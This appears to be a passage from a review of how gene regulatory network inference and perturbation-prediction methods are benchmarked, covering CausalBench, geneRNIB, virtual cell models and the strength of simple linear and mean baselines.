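For five types of blood cell, GENIE3's overlap ranged from 26% to 56%. The result for T cells was poor, probably because one of the studies contributed only 35 cells. Kang and colleagues also split one retina data set into halves, which removes differences between laboratories, and found that every method became less reproducible as they reduced the number of cells. With few cells, one partial-correlation program returned correlations outside the range from −1 to 1, most likely because genes far outnumbered cells.

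GENIE3 and GRNBoost2 have an advantage in this test because they consider only edges that start from a transcription factor, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. If 500 of the 6,212 retina genes encode transcription factors, there are about 3.1 million such edges, and two random lists of 100,000 would have 3% of their edges in common. For a method that considers all pairs of genes, the overlap would be 0.5%. The overlap in the retina data is far higher than both.

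A reproducible edge can still be wrong. An analysis of binding motifs supported only 1% of GRNBoost2's retina edges, and 4.2% appeared in a reference network for the retina. Both references are incomplete, but some of the recurring edges are probably wrong. Both retina data sets mixed many cell types, and genes that distinguish those types will correlate in any sample of the tissue, whether or not one regulates the other.

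Simulation can show how much an inferred network varies when the true network stays the same. BEELINE measured this by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges that two networks share divided by the number that appear in either. Across data sets simulated from the same synthetic network, the median was 0.62 for PIDC but only 0.28 to 0.35 for SINCERITIES, SCRIBE and SINGE. The most accurate methods on these data were among the less stable. *Approaches for Benchmarking Single-Cell Gene Regulatory Network Methods* (2024) describes a test of 15 methods on 139 simulated data sets that also gave inconsistent networks, and attributes the inconsistency to technical noise.

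### Different methods on one data set

Agreement between methods is lower. Chen and Mar found no edge in the stem-cell data that all three single-cell methods predicted. SCENIC recovered 11 reference edges, SCODE 26 and PIDC 17, and no two of them recovered the same edge. The general methods agreed more, probably because several of them use similar regressions.

McCalla and colleagues found that methods gave the most similar networks on two of the larger data sets and the least similar on the two smallest. Networks from correlation, SCENIC, PIDC and the Inferelator tended to be the most similar to those from other methods. Larger sets of genes also make agreement harder. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (November 2026) ran several methods on 221 genes that an experiment had perturbed one by one. The two most similar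 networks had a Jaccard similarity of only 4.8%, equivalent to two lists of 1,000 edges with 92 in common.

Averaging the methods' rankings helped in DREAM5, but in BEELINE the combined rankings did not consistently beat the best single method on real single-cell data. Averaging cannot recover much if most of the rankings are close to random. *EnsInfer* (2023) trains a classifier on the methods' outputs and reports better results than any single method. Unlike a plain average, a classifier can learn which methods to trust, but it needs known edges to learn from.

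### The same methods under different scoring rules

The top-ranked method can change with the way networks are scored, even when the networks themselves stay the same. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking*, used data from human kidney, lung and immune cells to count how often two methods switched order in the ranking when one part of the test changed.

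| What changed | Pairs that swapped places | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which candidate edges count | 22 of 135 | 16.3% | 11.0–23.4% |
| Tissue | 26 of 135 | 19.3% | 13.5–26.7% |
| Reference network | 34 of 106 | 32.1% | 24.0–41.5% |
| How gene names are matched | 0 of 165 | 0% | 0–2.3% |

Random rankings would swap about half of the method pairs, so the order of methods is far from arbitrary, but nearly a third of the comparisons changed with the reference. Rankings transferred less well between tissues when the candidates were restricted. Only 4.4% of comparisons changed from one tissue to another when all pairs of genes counted, but 31.1% changed with the narrowest set of transcription factors and targets.

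Kendiukhov also asked why rankings change when the set of candidate edges does. A narrower set usually contains a higher share of true edges, which raises every method's AUPR. Kendiukhov writes the difference between two methods' AUPRs as *b* × *g*, where *b* is the share of true edges and *g* is the difference in how well the methods separate true edges from false ones. Since *b* is always positive, changing it can enlarge or shrink the difference but cannot reverse its sign. The formula therefore guarantees that changes in *g* caused every reversal, although Kendiukhov presents this as a finding. Kendiukhov is still right that dividing scores by the chance level, as BEELINE does, will not make rankings stable.

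The exact rates are less certain than the intervals suggest. The six methods were GENIE3, GRNBoost2, SCENIC, the attention scores of a large neural network called scGPT, and random baselines. If two of the six were random, only six of every 15 pairs compared one real method with another. The intervals also do not account for the same methods appearing in many pairs. Kendiukhov tested the change of reference only on immune cells, and the rate reached 42.9% when a union of two curated databases replaced a network labelled "Beeline GSD". In BEELINE, GSD is a 19-gene model of sex determination. If this is the same network, it was a poor choice for scoring immune cells.

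McCalla and colleagues independently found that method rankings varied more between types of reference than between data sets. Results against binding data and results against perturbation data had a correlation of only 0.07 when measured by AUPR, and 0.55 when measured by the number of predictable factors. Calling one method the best therefore requires specifying the kind of edge it is best at finding.

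### Adding open chromatin and binding motifs

Much of the cell's DNA is packed so tightly that transcription factors cannot reach it. An assay called ATAC-seq uses an enzyme that inserts tags into the accessible stretches, known as open chromatin, and newer instruments can measure accessibility and RNA in the same cell. As Badia i Mompel (2025) recounts in *Understanding gene regulation through the analysis of omics data*, such technologies have led to many new inference methods. Skok Gibbs describes the usual way of turning accessibility into a list of possible edges:

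1. Find the open stretches of DNA.
2. Search them for motifs, the short sequences that particular factors prefer to bind.
3. Assign each stretch to a nearby gene.
4. Record every resulting pair of factor and gene in a table, the prior network.

Binding motifs can help distinguish direct from indirect regulation, which is difficult with expression data alone. In the cascade A→B→C, gene C should have a binding site for B but not for A. In a feed-forward loop, where A also regulates C directly, C should have sites for both. A motif also gives an edge its direction, from the transcription factor to the target gene. However, related factors often share a motif and, as with ChIP data, a binding site near a gene may not regulate it. The prior network is therefore a list of candidate edges, and expression data are needed to select among them.

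SCENIC+ links regions of open chromatin to genes whose expression varies with their accessibility, searches those regions for motifs, and keeps transcription factors whose expression also predicts the gene's. Tong and Pang note that it uses GRNBoost2 for this last step by default, so it still depends on the factor's own mRNA. Yuan and Duren (2024) designed LINGER to address the lack of independent conditions. It combines paired single-cell measurements with large collections of bulk data from many cell types, and uses known motifs to favour plausible edges.

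In the tests by McCalla and colleagues, the Inferelator and MERLIN performed best when they received a motif-based prior network and estimates of each transcription factor's activity. This extra information helped more than any choice among expression-only methods. For the mammalian cells, the prior came from separate accessibility experiments, not from the same single cells. Some of the gain may come from the prior alone, since a list of likely binding sites should do well against a reference made from binding experiments.

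Skok Gibbs tested several kinds of prior with several inference methods and found that how much the expression data add depends on the prior. For yeast, she also ran methods with no prior and with a shuffled prior as controls. Her GLM-Prior replaces the usual motif search with a neural network, trained on DNA sequences, that predicts whether a transcription factor regulates a gene.

GRETA is the broadest comparison of methods that combine data types. *Evaluating multimodal GRNs*, a guide to its gretapy software, lists 20 methods, 12 data sets and 25 evaluation tasks. GRETA also splits the methods into steps that can be replaced one at a time. The networks were highly sensitive to these replacements, and to whether RNA and accessibility were measured in the same cells or in separate ones. Even changing the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, could change the result.

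Not all methods are this sensitive to the seed. Almost all of those in BEELINE gave nearly identical networks when run again on the same data. *CardamomOT* (October 2026), which introduces a method based on a mechanistic model of gene expression, reports similar networks from five runs with different random starts on each of three data sets. The method's developers ran these tests themselves, and agreement between runs does not show whether the edges are real.

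In GRETA's evaluation, the networks did well at prediction tasks and recovered some known interactions. They did less well at identifying the causal effects seen in perturbation experiments. The CausalBench and geneRNIB benchmarks are also based on such experiments.

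## Tests against gene knockouts and other perturbations

When the true network is unknown, researchers can test an inferred edge by disabling the regulator and measuring whether the target changes. This test does not depend on a database of known interactions, but it cannot distinguish the regulator's direct targets from genes that respond indirectly.

### Perturb-seq

Knockout experiments traditionally needed a separate culture for each gene. Perturb-seq combines many of them in one pool of cells:

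1. Give the cells a library of guide RNAs, short molecules that each direct a CRISPR protein to one chosen gene. In the version called CRISPRi, the protein blocks the copying of the gene, which lowers its expression (a knockdown) but does not delete it.
2. Sequence the mRNA of every cell, along with a label that identifies its guide.
3. Group the cells by guide, and compare each group with control cells whose guide targets no gene.

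Two such screens have become standard test data, one on the human leukaemia cell line K562 and the other on the retinal cell line RPE1. The K562 data contain 310,385 cells and 2,058 different perturbations, according to *PSGRN* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

Cells receive guides at random, so perturbed and control cells should otherwise be alike. If gene C's expression in cells with a knockdown of gene A differs from its expression in control cells, the knockdown caused the difference, though possibly indirectly. Many of the genes in these screens do not encode transcription factors. Knocking down a ribosomal protein, for example, can change the expression of many genes without that protein binding near any of them.

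### HPN-DREAM: a withheld drug

Before these screens existed, a DREAM challenge called HPN-DREAM used withheld interventions to score networks of signalling proteins. These proteins relay messages inside a cell, often by attaching phosphate groups to one another. Hill, Heiser and colleagues (2016) report the results in *Inferring causal molecular networks*. The data covered four breast cancer cell lines under eight stimuli, with about 45 phosphorylated proteins measured at seven time points. Teams had to infer a separate network for each of the 32 combinations of cell line and stimulus.

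The training data came from untreated cells and from cells under three drug treatments that inhibit particular signalling proteins. The organisers kept back the data for a fourth drug, which inhibits the protein mTOR, and used them to score each network:

1. List the proteins whose levels changed when the drug inhibited mTOR.
2. Keep the edges of the submitted network above some confidence threshold, and list every protein that a directed path from mTOR can reach.
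3. Compare the two lists at every threshold to get an AUROC.

Hill and colleagues define precisely what an edge should mean. If A acts on B through C and the data include C, the network should contain A→C and C→B but not A→B. If the data omit C, A→B is correct. The score can't show whether a network follows this rule, because B is downstream of A either way. It also ignores edges that can't be reached from mTOR. A network of 45 proteins has 1,980 possible edges, and the test checks them through 44 yes-or-no answers.

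On average, 11.8 of the 74 teams did significantly better than chance for each combination of cell line and stimulus. The best team had a mean AUROC of 0.78, and a network combining all the submissions reached 0.80. Hill and colleagues conclude that inferring causal networks may be feasible in mammalian cells, meaning only that a method can beat chance.

Much of the success came from what biologists already knew. Eighteen teams started from a prior network of published interactions, and on average they beat 18 teams that did not (*p* = 0.03). The second-place entry was a prior network alone and did not use the measurements. When Hill and colleagues combined the teams' prior networks, the result scored 0.79, almost the same as the combination of all submissions. A good prior network did not guarantee a high rank, however, as the winner and the team in 43rd place both used the second-place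 prior network but analysed the data differently.

The data helped most where the prior was weakest, particularly in the cell line BT549. One method, FunChisq, ranked highly without using any prior knowledge. It also won a companion task on simulated data, in which the organisers hid the protein names.

In another task, teams had to predict protein levels under a drug missing from the training data. The two top-ranked entries averaged the training measurements. As in DREAM3, good predictions did not require a network, although Hill and colleagues suspect their error measure favoured averages.

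### CausalBench

*CausalBench* (2022) introduced a benchmark based on the K562 and RPE1 screens, and Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2025) give its full results in *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data*. They kept a perturbation only if it changed the expression of at least 50 genes, lowered its target's expression by at least 30% (where they could measure it), and left at least 100 usable cells. They also discarded cells in which the target's expression stayed above the 10th percentile of control values. After filtering, 622 perturbed genes remained in K562 and 383 in RPE1.

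Methods could only look for edges among these genes. The K562 screen measured 8,563 genes, so the table omits more than 90% of the genes that could carry an effect from one gene to another or confound a correlation.

The benchmark has two statistical metrics, which its developers calculate on the 20% of cells that they withhold from training:

- **Mean Wasserstein distance.** For each predicted edge A→B, this measures how far knocking down A shifts the distribution of B's expression. If the knockdown lowers B by 0.5 in every cell, the distance is 0.5. The score is the average over all predicted edges, and higher is better.
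- **False omission rate (FOR).** This is the share of gene pairs without a directed path in the predicted network for which the knockdown nevertheless has a significant effect. Lower is better. About 5% of unrelated pairs pass the significance test by chance, so even a perfect network would have a FOR of about 0.05.

A biological evaluation compares the inferred edges with databases of protein complexes, protein interactions and ChIP-seq binding. Chevalley and colleagues first removed every database link for which knocking down one gene had no significant effect on the other in the same cell line. On K562, 39% of the links between members of a protein complex passed this filter, but only 16% of the ChIP-seq links did. Randomly chosen pairs may respond just as often as the ChIP-seq pairs. Six methods share the worst false omission rate on K562, 0.185, probably because they predicted so few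 edges that nearly all pairs counted as absent. If so, about 18% of all pairs respond, and ChIP-seq binding doesn't help predict which ones.

The table gives results for K562. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall in the biological evaluation.

| Method | Uses knockdown data | Mean Wasserstein distance | FOR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GES | no | 0.160 | 0.185 | 0.013 |
| GIES | yes | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.023 |
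| DCDI-G | yes | 0.183 | 0.182 | 0.049 |
| GRNBoost | no | 0.132 | 0.122 | 0.175 |
| SparseRC | yes | 0.355 | 0.173 | 0.046 |
| Betterboost | yes | 0.447 | 0.175 | 0.053 |
| Guanlab, top 5,000 edges | yes | 0.386 | 0.142 | 0.223 |
| Mean Difference, top 5,000 edges | yes | 0.442 | 0.134 | 0.168 |
| Mean Difference, top 1,000 edges | yes | 0.590 | 0.169 | 0.039 |

Among the first four methods, which predate the benchmark, knockdown data gave no reliable advantage. GIES extends GES, the greedy search for a Bayesian network, to interventional data, but its scores are nearly the same as those of GES. DCDI-G fits an acyclic graph with neural networks. Its Wasserstein distance on K562 was 0.177 with a quarter of the perturbations and 0.183 with all of them. GRNBoost, a gradient-boosting relative of GENIE3 that ran on control cells alone, had the lowest FOR of any method, mainly because it predicts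 so many edges.

### What the challenge winners did differently

The early results led the developers to organise a contest in the spring of 2023. According to *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023), the ranking depended on the mean Wasserstein distance across training sets with 25% to 100% of the interventional data, and on how much that distance improved from the smallest set to the largest. The FOR did not count towards the ranking. Many participants had never worked on gene networks, and some had no background in biology.

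The most successful entries all compared perturbed cells directly with control cells, one pair of genes at a time. The simplest, Mean Difference, takes every perturbed gene A and every other gene B, calculates B's average expression in control cells and in cells with A knocked down, and ranks the pairs by the absolute difference. It is close to the knockout z-score that would have done so well in DREAM3, but it does not divide by a standard deviation.

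Betterboost tests whether the two distributions of B differ, ranks pairs by *p*-value, and uses GRNBoost's score to break ties. Guanlab trains a classifier without any known edges. It pools control cells with an equal number of cells in which A is knocked down, and labels the pair positive if the absolute correlation between A and B in the pool is above 0.1. The classifier learns to predict these labels from the average expression of both genes before and after the knockdown.

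Pooling control and perturbed cells turns the effect of a knockdown into a correlation. Suppose A and B are uncorrelated within each group, and the knockdown lowers A by two standard deviations and B by half of one. Their correlation in the pooled cells is 0.17, which is enough for a positive label.

SparseRC, in contrast, fits a linear acyclic model of the whole network and assumes that only a few initial disturbances account for each cell's expression. In cells where a gene has been knocked down, SparseRC drops that gene's incoming edges because its usual regulators no longer set its level. SparseRC ranked below the pairwise methods when every gene had been perturbed, but its score fell less when only a quarter had been. On K562, its Wasserstein distance fell from 0.355 to 0.321, while that of the top 1,000 edges of Mean Difference fell from 0.590 to 0.458.

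The improvement over earlier methods is large, but Mean Difference has an advantage that has little to do with regulation, because it ranks pairs by nearly the same quantity that the benchmark calculates. The benchmark uses the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, which is never smaller than the difference between their means and equals it if one distribution is a shifted copy of the other. The test cells are new, but they come from the same knockdowns as the training cells, so a high score is good evidence that an effect is reproducible but does not indicate whether it is direct.

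Chevalley and colleagues acknowledge that many of the winners' edges are probably indirect. In RPE1, for instance, Mean Difference linked the gene EIF3B to several ribosomal proteins, as biologists would expect, but it also predicted links with RUVBL1 that other genes may well mediate. Guanlab's top 1,000 edges included neither group. The biological evaluation provides some independent support, since Guanlab's top 5,000 edges did best in both cell lines. However, the reference set for that evaluation contains only links that had already passed a test for a response to the knockdown, so it also favours methods that detect responses.

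Mean Difference gives no information about the targets of a gene that nobody has perturbed. One workaround is to predict the results of the missing knockdowns with a model and add them to the data. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, published in October 2025, reports that this lowered the FOR of the leading challenge methods.

### PSGRN

The Guanlab team has since developed its entry into a method called PSGRN. Like the original entry, PSGRN labels gene pairs by correlation and trains a classifier on their average expression. It then repeats the training to correct labels that were probably wrong.

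When PSGRN was trained on all the K562 perturbations, 99.5% of its top 1,000 pairs showed a significant response in the withheld cells, compared with 81% when it was trained on the smallest share of them. It can also run on control cells alone, in which case 70% of its top 1,000 pairs responded in K562 and 38% in RPE1. Withholding entire perturbations from training is a harder test than the usual one, because the method has no data on the responses it must predict. When Song and colleagues did this, PSGRN's Wasserstein distance was on average more than twice that of GRNBoost.

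Most of PSGRN's performance comes from the correlations, however. When Song and colleagues averaged the Wasserstein distance over different shares of the interventional data, PSGRN scored 0.325 on K562 and 0.377 on RPE1. Taking the 1,000 most correlated pairs gave 0.293 and 0.326, while DCDI-G and GRNBoost stayed between 0.10 and 0.13. Repeated training moved known interactions in K562 up by an average of only about 9,400 places in a ranking of some 386,000 pairs. The team also chose PSGRN's settings by their scores on the test cells, so its results are probably slightly optimistic.

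### geneRNIB

CausalBench covers two cell lines and one kind of perturbation. *geneRNIB* originally compared ten methods on five data sets with eight metrics, and is meant to grow as researchers add more. Its *Leaderboard* now covers eleven data sets. Besides CRISPRi screens, they include experiments that activate genes, overexpress transcription factors, or treat blood cells with drugs or immune signals. Two data sets combine RNA with chromatin accessibility.

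The metrics measure how well a network accounts for such data. geneRNIB's *Overview* describes a Wasserstein metric like the one in CausalBench, and regression metrics that measure how well a gene's inferred regulators predict its expression. Only links from transcription factors to genes count, and geneRNIB's *GRN evaluation* limits each network to 50,000 links.

In the original comparison, simple methods based on correlation often matched or beat more complex ones. Stock (2025) also finds, in *Incorporation of prior knowledge to improve gene regulatory network inference*, that complex methods do not consistently beat correlation, but Stock also worked on geneRNIB, so this is not independent confirmation. The regression metrics may contribute to the result, because a factor that only shares a regulator with a gene can predict that gene well.

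The leaderboard's rules have the opposite bias. A metric counts for a data set only if the best method beats a minimum score and a negative control, and the range of scores is at least 20% of their mean. This excludes tests on which all methods do about equally well, so the leaderboard omits cases where extra complexity makes no difference. The final score averages percentile ranks, so a method can rank first without being accurate.

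### Why causal methods fell short

In theory, interventions should resolve much of the ambiguity in observational data. Weak knockdowns are unlikely to be the main reason the older causal methods gained so little in CausalBench, since the filtering removed 70% of the perturbations in K562 and 84% in RPE1. The remaining data contained usable information, because Mean Difference and Guanlab improved steadily as they received more perturbations. A simulation in *Perturbations more reliably measure fine-scale network structure than coexpression* (Aguirre, Spence and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that perturbation data reveal the details of a network better than coexpression does.

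GES, GIES and DCDI could not handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues ran them on smaller groups and merged the results. If 622 genes are split into 12 equal groups, only 8% of gene pairs fall within a group, and the method cannot predict an edge for any other pair. Each group also omits regulators assigned to other groups, which creates hidden confounders. But network size can't be the whole explanation, because NOTEARS handled every gene at once and did no better on the Wasserstein distance.

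*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* separates the effects of network size and measurement noise by simulating knockdowns in networks with known edges. With ten genes and no measurement noise, DCDI and AVICI (a neural network pretrained on simulated data) recovered the network best, scoring 0.90 and 0.92 on a version of F1 that favors precision, compared with 0.80 for Mean Difference. DCDI and AVICI still led with 40 genes but needed thousands of cells. When the 40-gene data included realistic noise and dropout, Mean Difference performed best, with an AUPR of 0.62.

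Noise therefore seems to cause much of the poor performance, as it did in the simulations by Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues. On data from real melanoma cells, most of the causal methods scored close to a random network even with just 40 genes, few enough for DCDI to process in one run.

The older methods also made poor use of the intervention data. Several challenge teams adjusted DCDI's settings and gained little, so bad settings were probably not the problem. SparseRC, however, had more than twice the Wasserstein distance of the linear version of NOTEARS on K562, although both assume a linear network without cycles, so a causal model can evidently benefit from knockdowns if it handles them properly. Chevalley and colleagues suspect that ruling out cycles also hurts performance, because Mean Difference and Guanlab do not rule them out. The melanoma data offer limited support for this.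 Bicycle, which allows feedback, ranked second to Mean Difference at predicting which genes would respond in randomly chosen sets, but its noise model, designed for single-cell counts, may also explain that result.

Part of the winners' lead comes from the metrics. Take the cascade A→B→C again, with knockdowns of two units, and add a weaker true edge from D to E:

| Edge | Status | Wasserstein distance |
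|---|---|---|
| A→B | true | 1.60 |
| B→C | true | 1.60 |
| A→C | false, indirect | 1.28 |
| D→E | true | 0.60 |

A network of the three true edges has a mean distance of 1.27. Replacing D→E with the false edge A→C raises the mean to 1.49. The FOR would penalise the omission of D→E, but neither metric penalises A→C for being indirect.

The metrics only partly explain Mean Difference's lead, because it also came first in the noisy 40-gene simulation, where the scorers knew every true edge and counted indirect effects as errors. But that network had only 40 edges, so it had few long chains through which a knockdown could cause indirect effects. In K562, where nearly a fifth of all gene pairs appear to respond, indirect effects probably make up a much larger share of the edges Mean Difference predicts.

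## Predicting the effects of perturbations not yet made

Perturb-seq data can also test a model without a reference network. Unlike in CausalBench's usual test, researchers withhold some perturbations entirely, train the model on the rest, and compare its forecasts with the expression measured in the withheld experiments. A model that could forecast new experiments would be valuable because 20,000 human genes form about 200 million pairs, too many for any laboratory to perturb.

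The withheld experiment may perturb a gene that no training experiment perturbed, or a new combination of genes. It may also repeat a known perturbation in a different type of cell. Researchers often call the neural networks built for these tasks virtual cell models. Some are foundation models, which first learn general patterns from large collections of cells. scGPT, for example, learned from 33 million cells by predicting the expression of genes hidden from it.

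GEARS, an influential early model, uses shared annotations of gene function to predict the effects of perturbing new genes. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (Roohani, Huang and Leskovec, 2023) compared it with a baseline that predicted no change and with one that inferred a regulatory network and passed each perturbation's effect along the edges. GEARS beat both. The single-gene test did not include the average response to other perturbations as a baseline, which proved much harder to beat.

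### Deep learning against simple baselines

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested GEARS, another deep learning model called CPA, and five foundation models, including scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. They used four baselines:

- **No change.** Every gene stays at its average level in control cells.
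- **Additive.** The effect of perturbing two genes is the sum of their separate effects on log expression. If A raises a gene by 1.0 and B raises it by 0.5, the forecast is 1.5.
- **Mean.** Every new perturbation produces the average expression profile of the training perturbations.
- **Linear.** Genes with similar expression patterns have similar effects when perturbed.

The linear model has the form

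Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

where Y contains the expression of each gene after each training perturbation and b contains each gene's average. G describes every measured gene by ten numbers, which come from a principal-component analysis of Y, and P contains the rows of G for the perturbed genes. Fitting the model means finding the 10 × 10 matrix W. To forecast a new knockdown, one inserts that gene's row of G in place of P.

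Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested predictions for pairs of genes using data from an experiment that had raised the expression of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in K562 cells. They trained the models on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, then used them to predict the other 62 pairs. Over five random splits, every deep learning model had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline, which used no data on pairs.

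The additive baseline cannot predict interactions, the cases where a pair's effect differs from the sum of its two single-gene effects. The full data contained 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene. No model identified them better than the no-change baseline. That baseline can compete because the most common kind of interaction was buffering, in which the real effect is smaller than the sum, and the baseline predicts zero wherever the additive model predicts a large effect. The deep learning models also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, where the effect exceeds the sum, and were usually wrong when they did.

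The test on single-gene perturbations not seen in training used CRISPRi data from K562 and RPE1 cells. No deep learning model consistently beat the mean or the linear baseline. For most genes, scGPT's predictions did not vary across perturbations, and GEARS's predictions varied much less than the measurements.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then gave the linear model the gene descriptions that scGPT or scFoundation had learned. This version beat the mean, but it did not consistently beat the linear model that used only the training data. Only taking P from a perturbation screen in the other cell line improved predictions consistently. Data on perturbations therefore helped more than data on millions of unperturbed cells.

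The study used only four data sets and did not remove perturbations that might have failed. Poor handling of the models is less likely to explain the results, since Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' original developers to review their code. Other groups got similar results. Csendes, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction*, found that the training mean beat scGPT and scFoundation. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, found that another simple average beat deep learning models.

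### Does a regulatory network help?

Some forecasting methods take a regulatory network as input and learn to predict each gene's expression from its regulators. To forecast a knockout, they can start from a control profile, change the value of the perturbed gene, and calculate the expression of its targets. *A systematic comparison of computational methods for expression forecasting* (Kernfeld, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested these and other methods on 11 large perturbation data sets. The results depended strongly on the metric, and by simple metrics such as mean squared error, the methods seldom beat simple baselines.

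One control in this study was an empty network. If no gene has any regulators, the best prediction for each gene is its average in the training data, so the empty network is equivalent to the mean baseline. By squared error, therefore, real networks seldom did much better than no network. *A recap of virtual cell releases circa June 2025* (2025), a post on Kernfeld's blog, concludes that network models do not yet work for predicting the detailed outcome of new genetic perturbations.

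*Bias-variance analysis*, a supplement to the forecasting study, shows that a model with the right regulators can have a larger squared error than one in which perturbations do nothing, so a larger error does not prove a network wrong. Suppose a regulator with activity *x* changes a gene by βx, with noise of variance σ². Fitting the correct model requires estimating β from data, which adds x²σ² / Σx_i² to its expected error, where the sum runs over the training samples. Assuming no effect adds x²β² instead, so the no-effect model has the smaller expected error whenever β² < σ² / Σx_i².

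With four training samples at *x* = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the no-effect model is better for any effect smaller than 0.25. Now suppose the regulator changes 20 genes by 1.0 and leaves another 980 alone. The added error, summed over genes, is:

| Genes scored | No-effect model | Model that estimates every effect |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 20 | 62.5 |
| The 20 that respond | 20 | 1.25 |

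Which model ranks higher depends on which genes are scored. Scoring only the responsive genes favours the model that has learned something about regulation, but it leaves out that model's false predictions for the other 980 genes.

### Metrics that reward the average response

Pearson delta, a common metric, is the correlation across genes between the predicted and observed changes from control. If many perturbations cause a similar response, a model can score well by predicting that response every time. For example, if the shared part accounts for half the variance of each response and the rest is uncorrelated with it, predicting only the shared part gives a correlation of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 for every perturbation, even though the prediction contains no information about how one knockdown differs from another.

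*Systema*, a 2025 framework for evaluating predictions of perturbation effects, uses the term "systematic variation" for differences between perturbed and control cells that are shared across perturbations. On ten data sets, simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT. For a pair of genes, the framework averages the profiles for the two single perturbations, using the overall mean for any gene whose perturbation was not in the training data.

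The shared response includes signs of red blood cell development as well as stress and slower growth. When Kernfeld averaged all the perturbed cells in the K562 experiment on gene pairs, the 100 genes that rose most included six haemoglobin genes and others typical of developing red blood cells. The GEARS paper had presented a predicted group of perturbations with high red-cell markers as evidence that the model could find new cell states. But those markers were already raised in the average of the training data, and remained so after Kernfeld removed the 11 single-gene perturbations most associated with the red-cell state.

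Researchers at Shift Bioscience and the University of Toronto responded to the negative benchmarks by giving more weight to genes whose measured expression differs most from the training mean. With this weighting, GEARS beat the mean. Kernfeld objects that the comparison is unfair to the mean, because any forecast will look poor if the weights favour the genes it gets most wrong.

Retrieval metrics avoid that problem by testing whether the forecast for a perturbation is closer to its real outcome than the forecasts for other perturbations. A model that makes the same forecast for every perturbation can do no better than chance. But a forecast can pass by being slightly closer than the others while still being far from the real outcome.

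### Models that beat the baselines

Several models released in 2025 did better, mostly by using additional information or attempting an easier task. Kernfeld's recap covers the following three:

| Model | Task | Additional information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TxPert | New genes, and known perturbations in new cell types | Databases of related genes and proteins, plus company data | Beat all the methods compared, including averages |
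| State | Known perturbations in new cell types | The same perturbations in other cells | Beat baselines on most combinations of metric and data set |
| Ambrosia | New combinations of transcription factors | Representations from a model of protein sequences | It or its linear version came first in every test |

These results are good evidence that forecasting can improve on an average, but weaker evidence for complex models, because most of TxPert's advantage came from one public database of protein associations. For genetic perturbations, State was also worse than the linear baseline at predicting the genes with the largest changes, although it was much better at predicting which genes would change at all.

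*In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* presents a model that also predicts the effects of known perturbations in new contexts. Kernfeld notes that the paper omits an obvious baseline, which assumes that a perturbation has the same effect in every cell type, but was impressed by one application. The model predicted that statins would raise the expression of *PKD1*, the gene behind an inherited kidney disease, in kidney cells. Health records then showed slower progression to kidney failure among patients who took statins, though other differences between the patients could explain this.

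The Arc Institute, which developed State, launched the Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025 as an open contest on new stem-cell data. Entrants had to predict the effects of knockdowns already tested in other cell types, and the score combined retrieval, the recovery of changed genes, and absolute error. On 17 July, an entry called "random_baseline" ranked second among 164 participants. It had disappeared two days later, and its name may not have described the method used, so its rank is weak evidence about the scoring.

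No method has clearly performed best in broader tests. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li et al., 2026) evaluated 13 methods and baselines on 25 data sets with 24 metrics. PerturbNet was best at identifying which genes respond to new single and combined perturbations, but no method generalised consistently across cell types. Fine-tuned foundation models still underestimated synergy. In *VCBench* (2026), models were more accurate overall on gene pairs when training had covered more of the genes in those pairs, but they recovered few of the genes that really changed. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether foundation models outperform simple ones.

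### From forecasts to networks

The DREAM3 and HPN-DREAM contests showed that good forecasts do not require a model of the connections between genes. Losing either of two proteins in the same complex often has similar effects, so a list of complexes can support a good forecast without information about how the effects spread. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites a parallel from physics, in which neural networks accurately predicted planetary orbits without having learned Newtonian mechanics.

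If forecasts were perfect, one could invert the predicted responses of a fully measured linear system to recover the direct effects, just as with real perturbations. But the inversion is impossible if two perturbations have identical predicted responses, and small errors dominate the result if the responses are nearly identical. A model that always predicts something close to the average response is therefore nearly useless for recovering direct effects, even if its average error is small.

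In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang tested how well inferred networks are preserved when predictions replace experimental data. Their 2026 benchmark, PerturbCausal, passes predictions from GEARS, CPA, Geneformer and State to four causal discovery algorithms: GIES, PC, NOTEARS and inspre, the sparse-inverse method of Brown and colleagues. The data came from the K562 and RPE1 knockdown screens and the K562 experiment on gene pairs.

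Networks recovered using forecasts from GEARS, CPA or Geneformer were not significantly better than those from a sparse linear regression on control cells alone, so the simulated knockdowns added no detectable causal information. State did clearly better, with an F1 of 0.462. A precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.68 would give the same F1, with most of the real interventional edges recovered among many false ones. The score alone therefore does not support Alwani and Wang's description of more than half of the real edges as unrecovered.

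They trace the failure to models that predict similar, widespread responses to different perturbations. This explains the seemingly conflicting complaints that the forecasts vary too little and that the predicted effects are too large. A model that predicts changes in hundreds of genes after every knockdown has both faults, and a discovery algorithm will tend to treat those changes as evidence of regulation.

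Alwani and Wang also tried a correction called quantile matching, which replaces the largest predicted effect with the largest real one, the second largest with the second largest real one, and so on. The distribution of effect sizes then matches exactly, but a gene that the model wrongly ranked first still gets the largest effect. The correction closed only about 40% of the gap in network recovery. Alwani and Wang attribute the rest to errors in how the genes' responses vary together.

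### Inside scGPT and Geneformer

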